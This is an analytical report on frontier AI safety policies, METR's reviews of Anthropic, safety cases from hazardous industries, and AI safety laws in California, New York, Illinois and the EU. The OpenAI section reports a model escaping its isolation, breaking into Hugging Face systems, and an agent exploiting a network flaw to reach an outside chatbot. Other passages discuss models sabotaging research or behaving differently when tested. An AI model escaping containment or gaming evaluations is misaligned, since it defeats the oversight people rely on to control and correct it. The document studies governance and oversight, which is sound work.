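In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from its first year under its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

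Disclosing these lapses was useful, since outsiders could not easily have found them. But Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the specific margin, because nobody yet knew how to measure one reliably. These rule changes may have been sensible, but a laboratory that misses an inspection deadline cannot change its own inspection schedule.

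In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before it reached the current one. It explained that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A biosafety level 3 lab protects people from many different airborne germs, but a filter that blocks questions about anthrax does not stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research. Numbered levels were therefore a poor fit for AI from the start, and would have been even with committees and inspectors.

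The policy did lead to stronger safeguards. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Biosafety officers treat an unfamiliar germ in a similar way.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. That may be right, but a laboratory that wanted to relax its level 3 rules a week before receiving tuberculosis bacteria would first have had to persuade someone outside the organization.

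### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI originally graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, but kept only the two highest grades in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, a model with a "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines separate critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and regularly tests whether models are approaching them.

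These frameworks also don't make companies answer to an outside body. Company staff review the evidence, and company leaders decide. By 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both qualified their commitments. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which might protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

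### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". The company kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. For more dangerous capabilities, it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe.

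Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting a model's weights against well-resourced states is now mainly an industry recommendation. Anthropic had presented some of these measures as its own commitments in the earlier policy.

The most disputed change was the removal of the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. One applies if it clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could transform the pace of AI research. The other applies if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and it requires Anthropic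 to match them.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic can still pause in that situation, as it said explicitly in April 2026, but the policy no longer requires it to.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as ambitious but not binding. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must explain how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which could be dangerous before any customer sees them.

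Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about the risk. The board and the Trust then receive the report, but they must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models reduce its own contribution to the danger.

External review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their opinion. But they normally receive the report after executives have approved it, and they can't block a model. An institutional biosafety committee, by contrast, reviews risky experiments before they begin and can refuse to approve them.

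### Honesty about limits or a broken promise

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first but later approved of it with reservations. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause even under the old policy, and they preferred that the company be honest about its limits rather than keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

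They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive. If a company must buy very expensive security or stop work when a model crosses a threshold, it has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, which may mislead the public about the risk.

Snap had a similar reason to rate its chatbot's risk as medium rather than high. A threshold that is burdensome to cross could also work like Karkkainen's penalty default and encourage a company to build safer models. But this is likely only if someone outside the company can tell whether the model became safer or the company merely judged it more generously.

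An alternative to removing the penalty would be to let someone other than the developer decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Biosafety takes this approach with select agents, since laboratories don't write the list. Anthropic suggests in version 3.0 of its framework that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

Williams and Freund summarise the views of critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise or of having made it sound firmer than it was. Anthropic had called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote in the second version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The corresponding clause in the first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.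 Readers of the original policy in 2023 therefore had good reason to expect a pause.

Williams and Freund point out that a credible signal of danger was also lost. A real pause might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if competition is the obstacle.

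The critics describe more accurately what Anthropic led people to expect. Anthropic's argument about incentives is also plausible, but it is at least as good a reason to remove the company's control over the threshold as to remove the pause.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Most of the outside scrutiny of Anthropic's reports has come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This scrutiny began before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible.

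In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It published another sabotage report and shared an unredacted version with METR. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed that threshold and the duty to make an affirmative case once a model crossed it.

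Anthropic revised its February sabotage report in response to METR's comments and sent the new version on March 3. METR (2026) expected the company to reflect the revisions in its public report.

The first Risk Report, also from February, put the risk from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR published two versions of this review as well, and again expected Anthropic to revise its public report (METR, 2026). These exchanges show that an outside reviewer can improve a company's arguments, though neither is known to have changed a decision about a model.

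Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, breaks the case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, into eight claims and their supporting evidence. Two of the claims are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment should cause little harm.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. The failure recalls the CDC's anthrax accident, in which people relied on a safeguard that wasn't working. The Risk Report did at least make the gap public.

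In April, the Trust gained the power to demand an external review. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's first findings on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

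That reason for reassurance will stop applying as models become more capable. METR's conclusion gives little support for relying on the same safeguards with the much stronger models that a safety framework is supposed to prepare for.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. But METR had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without inspecting the company's systems. A biosafety inspector who could see only the laboratory's own account and needed its permission to publish would have little independence.

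METR had much more direct evidence for its next assessment, in which it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

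METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since publishing the details could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

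The terms were better than in October in one respect. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator or court with access to the original could use such a table to decide what to ask for.

On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

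### Crossing the research threshold

Anthropic had revised that threshold repeatedly since early 2025.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic; a second, higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
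| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress also had to be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI |

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

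The July change made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, and AI tools kept it at that pace when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. This is twice the rate without AI, because threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold, so it could meet the April definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It would not meet the July definition, because progress was no faster than before.

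Anthropic argued that the threshold should detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI and progress keeps accelerating. Steady progress, by contrast, might continue at the same pace. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic changed the definition only months before it might have had to declare the threshold met, and nobody outside the company could block the change.

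Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a securities filing for its planned public offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the July definition covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

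The declaration is consistent with Anthropic's argument that removing a heavy penalty makes a company more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold. But the company was under other pressures. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. US securities law makes companies liable for materially misleading statements in such filings, and Anthropic had already warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It is therefore unclear how much the softer policy contributed.

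Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. It brought into effect a list of Anthropic's own plans:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training problems
- systematically assess whether its models behave as intended
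- make its internal testing better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty programme
- report on all of this in Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent expert body

Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April, long before November. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the testing goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties related to biological weapons. This suggests that public goals can lead a company to do the work even without a penalty for missing them, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met them.

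It is unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The detailed rules require one when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded "crosses the threshold" and the public version omits important information. Anthropic based its declaration on expected future models and had just decided that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. It could therefore argue that no current model makes the review compulsory, although the list of plans for this threshold includes an outside review.

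Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could catch problems that a reviewer reading a finished report would miss, though the company still decides how to respond to those problems.

Amodei also rejects a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On November 30 the company announced that it had taken the narrower step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic can still develop such models and use them internally,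 which could further speed up its research.

The policy did not require such a pause, and it sets no conditions for ending one. Version 3.4, from July, was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on December 2, so the company alone could decide when to resume releases.

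## Safety cases from hazardous industries to AI companies, 1988 to 2026

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in the 1960s and extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. Anthropic drew on them for its affirmative case, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI began to adopt them by name. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, and if the argument fails, the operator has no basis for running the plant. An environmental impact statement, by contrast, can describe severe damage and still satisfy the law.

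### Claim, argument and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. An onboard neural network examines each image and alerts a ground station when it detects a fire. The safety case's main claim would be that the service is safe enough for the emergency services to use in a particular region.

To support that claim, engineers first work out how the service could contribute to harm, and then set requirements that somebody can test.

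| Hazard | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The emergency services miss a fire | Detect 95% of the active fires the satellite captures, locate each to within 200 metres, and report it within three hours of its start |
| Crews go to a fire that doesn't exist | Raise false alarms no more often than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month |

The evidence would include the network's results on test images. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. It has to show, for example, that a 95% detection rate is high enough and that the test images resemble what the satellite will see. A network that found 97% of fires in summer images might do much worse on winter ones. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that a reviewer can look for poorly supported branches.

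### Nuclear power and Piper Alpha

In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material. In response, Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. The regulator set goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, because operators knew their plants best and detailed rules could become outdated as the technology changed.

Offshore oil adopted the method after a much deadlier accident. On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping into shared pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

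Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The Department of Energy had both promoted oil production and regulated its safety, and Cullen found its inspections superficial. He recommended moving safety to a separate regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and requiring a safety case for every platform. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run a platform until the Executive had accepted its case. The operator had to identify the major hazards and make the risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit.

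A safety case also has to stay true as the plant ages. In 2018 the energy company EDF inspected the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland and found about 370 cracks, more than the 350 the safety case allowed. With too many cracks, the core might distort in an earthquake and stop the control rods from shutting the reactor down. EDF kept the reactor off while it gathered more evidence and wrote a new case. EDF wrote the case because it knew the reactor best, but the nuclear regulator had to decide whether it was good enough. In August 2020 the regulator allowed a restart for about six months of operation.

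### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Over the previous few years, the Ministry of Defence's contractors and staff had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Its design had for decades allowed fuel to escape onto a pipe hot enough to ignite it. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

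Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. This was symbolic compliance, similar to the ritual Michael Power found in auditing.

The Ministry of Defence had also adopted the safety case without the outside regulator that nuclear operators faced. The ministry team that accepted the Nimrod's case also had to keep the aircraft flying and control its costs. QinetiQ's role as independent reviewer shows that hiring one is a poor substitute for a regulator if nobody checks that the reviewer does the job. The government created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

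### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias even when the work is careful. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson wanted them to look for ways the system could cause harm. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

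Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that there is little evidence that safety cases work. They argue that the nature of risk makes good evidence hard to produce, and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, since the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case also thought the aircraft was safe. British waters have not had another platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha, but Britain changed the regulator and the platforms' emergency equipment at about the same time as it introduced safety cases offshore. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence".

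Defenders have a better answer to the charge of bias, which is that reviewers are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument proves otherwise, and that a written argument is easier to attack than an engineer's private confidence. Habli and colleagues add that a safety case is mainly a way of thinking about danger throughout a system's life, and becomes a bureaucratic exercise when people produce only the document. But that defence would excuse almost any failure, because its supporters can always blame the wrong mindset.

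Both answers to the charge of bias depend on a reviewer who wants to find mistakes and can act on them. Buhl and colleagues draw the same lesson from other industries. A company that copies the safety case without such a reviewer takes on its tendency towards bias without the main protection against it.

### The first proposals for AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI and described four arguments a developer might make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one, and that trustworthy AI advisers had judged it safe.

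Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sketched a safety case later that year for a model that anyone could use free online. They treated the risk as unacceptable if the model had a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event that killed at least 1,000 people. Experts would decide which abilities a model would need to cause such an event. The developer would then test for those abilities, and outsiders would try to draw them out. The tests would include a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools. Once improvements used up that margin, the developer would need a new safety case.

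The sketch relies on an inability argument, as most early AI safety cases do. This was the easiest argument to support with existing tests, but it fails once a model gains the dangerous ability. Companies were already close to that point in 2026. METR's tentative reassurance about Anthropic's July models rested mainly on their limited abilities. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone yet knew how to support the other three arguments reliably.

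The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot add much to the danger of cyberattacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a basic flaw in that template, which places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. The equivalent in the wildfire example would be reporting the 95% detection rate without explaining why it was high enough.

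### What AI safety cases left out

Researchers justify AI safety cases partly by their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the AI versions omit the practices other industries rely on. They describe a loss in transfer, although they don't use the term.

Their main complaint is that most AI proposals focus too late, on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it come later. An AI developer that first looks for dangers in a finished model can no longer easily change the training data or the design. Environmental and privacy assessments often came too late for the same reason.

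Feakins and colleagues also recommend some ordinary tools of safety engineering. One is a hazard log, a running record of each danger and who is dealing with it. Another is a formal decision about residual risk, the danger that remains after every precaution. Suppose a model has learned facts that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer might train the model to refuse requests for them, find that some requests still succeed, and add another safeguard. A named person would then have to accept the remaining risk or pay for further work. If a catastrophe followed, investigators could find out who had accepted the risk and on what evidence.

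The criticism about timing is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run and to update it after release. But they say much less about how to do either than about the case for release, and later work largely kept the emphasis on release.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss "risk cases". Clymer's group suggested that someone outside the company write a risk case arguing that the model is dangerous, so that reviewers could compare both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. But the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's recommendation, made after the Nimrod crash, to replace the safety case with a shorter risk case. Its decision not to make that change doesn't show that an opposing document would be useless. An opposing document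 is also one of the few proposals that directly address Leveson's worry about bias.

The standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" may also be hard to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues suggest using it to handle a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. But in British practice, the standard applies only to risks below a maximum tolerable level, and an activity above that level has to stop whatever the cost. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive puts the limit for a member of the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Nobody with authority over AI companies has set an equivalent limit, so each company can choose its own.

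### A safety case for each use

*The BIG Argument* (balanced, integrated and grounded) starts from the principle that safety depends on where and how people use a system. Habli and colleagues propose linking several arguments, so that a hospital using an AI model would argue that its whole system is safe and could draw on the developer's separate argument about the model. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits and who bears the risk.

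One example concerns software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suddenly changing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The researchers compared the software's recommendations with doctors' decisions in the same 2,160 cases.

| Who chose the dose | Cases with a large, sudden change |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
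| Original software | 756 (35%) |
| Software after changes to its training | 170 (8%) |

The researchers started from a danger to patients, traced it to the software's training, and changed the training to penalise large jumps in dose. A general test of the software's medical knowledge might never have revealed the problem. The retrained software still made large dose changes more than twice as often as doctors did, so the result does not show that it was safe.

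This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot with millions of users. Its developer can't write a separate safety case for every hospital, school and bank, and most customers don't have enough information about the model to write their own. The danger of a biological weapon also doesn't depend on which product the user opens. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities are worrying in any setting, so they include an argument about the general-purpose model. Their proposal therefore supplements the capability tests that AI companies already run.

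It also makes safety cases much larger, because a developer would have to address fairness, privacy and human autonomy as well as physical danger, and explain the trade-offs between them. This could expose harms that a narrow case would miss. But after the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave wanted short documents that the people responsible would read, and a case this broad could become another that nobody checks. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems, which would help show whether the benefits justify the extra work.

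### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after one of its models escaped from a test in July 2026. The unreleased research model got around the controls meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, that it had paused some training for two weeks. The company also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behaved.

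On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. By starting with training, OpenAI addressed the main complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, at least on paper.

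OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm.

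The claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet resembles the claims engineers traditionally put in a safety case, because it concerns a particular set of computers and can be tested. OpenAI tests it continually by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The claim had already failed once since July. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

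Like EDF at Hunterston, OpenAI found that its safeguards no longer matched its assumptions and stopped work to gather evidence. However, OpenAI could decide for itself whether the evidence justified restarting, whereas EDF had to convince a regulator.

The evidence from isolated training is also of limited use once staff start working with the model, because the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code. The company then has to depend more on the model behaving well, which is much harder to test than a network barrier.

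### Who can reject an AI company's case

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. People outside management therefore have some power to refuse, but they still belong to the organisation whose case they are judging.

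Other companies have similar arrangements. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists Google DeepMind's own safety councils among the bodies that approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

| Safety case | Who prepares it | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant or oil platform | The operator | A government regulator |
| Nimrod aircraft | BAE Systems and the ministry's project team | The ministry's project team |
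| OpenAI's models | Company staff | Company leaders and a board committee |
| Google DeepMind's models | Company staff | Internal councils |
| Anthropic's models | Company staff | The chief executive and safety officer, and in some cases the board and Trust |

The AI companies' arrangements are closer to the ministry's in 2006 than to a nuclear plant's. Companies do not need a regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union to accept a safety case before they train or release a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model under the EU's AI Act, but the company does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

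Outside scrutiny of OpenAI is increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could spot the kind of unfinished work that QinetiQ missed. But evaluation is only part of a nuclear regulator's job, which also includes deciding whether the reactor may run.

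OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Buhl and colleagues expected that building a capable regulator would take time and might require unusually high salaries to attract experts from AI companies. They suggested starting with an advisory body and adding powers as it gains experience. This would avoid giving a veto to people who can't yet judge the evidence, but AI companies could release several generations of models before the body had the power to refuse one.

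### The evidence that AI companies lack

Even a regulator with full power to reject a safety case would find it hard to know what to accept. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million a year on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a system runs for *n* years without such an event, the regulator can be 95% confident that the annual rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming the limit by experience alone would therefore take 30 million years without such an event, or 3,000 years with 10,000 identical systems running at once.

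Nuclear engineers can't wait that long either, so they combine the failure rates of individual parts. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and a backup pump is equally reliable, both should fail about once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Multiplying the rates works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

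AI developers have no comparable failure rates to multiply. They can measure how often a model refuses a set of dangerous requests, but attackers keep inventing new ones, and a trick that gets past the model's training may also get past the software that screens its answers. Buhl and colleagues add that a model, unlike a pump, may deliberately behave differently in tests. If so, even many good test results could reflect only the model's ability to recognise a test.

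Operating history could fill part of the gap. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its advanced models, and the failures of July and September exposed weaknesses that its earlier precautions had missed. But a reactor may run for 40 years with much the same design, while an AI company replaces its best model within months. The new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, so years of safe use of earlier models would support only a weak claim about it. A long record can mislead even when the design stays the same, as when three decades of flights by the same type of aircraft led the Nimrod team to overlook the hot pipe.

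The wildfire service does one job in one region, so its engineers can list the main hazards and choose suitable test images. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same for uses its customers haven't yet invented. It could limit the first release to a few customers and tasks, make a safety case for those, and extend the case as evidence accumulates. Buhl and colleagues think more capable models may need such narrow cases, but a company that wants to sell its model to everyone has a reason to resist them.

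## Frontier safety frameworks as law, 2025 to 2026

On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which had been voluntary until then. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and in the European Union a safety framework has become the normal way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act.

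Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts advising the governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Legislators then narrowed SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft let the attorney general update the definitions that decide whom the law covers, but the final version leaves this to the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it.

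Companies wrote the first frameworks, and California adopted their basic design. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. This adoption of company practice resembles the legal endogeneity that Lauren Edelman found in employment law, but the process took decades there, while California's statute came two years after Anthropic's first policy.

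New York then copied California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of California's findings with the name of the state changed, including the hope that AI will improve wildfire forecasting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had started out much stronger. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill lost a requirement for outside auditors. The version legislators passed in June 2025 still banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that removed this ban and signed it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

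### What each law requires

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary; regulators receive fuller versions |
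| What they report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risk from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general and a new state office that can make rules | The attorney general, the emergency agency and an auditor whom the developer hires | The European Commission's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
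| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

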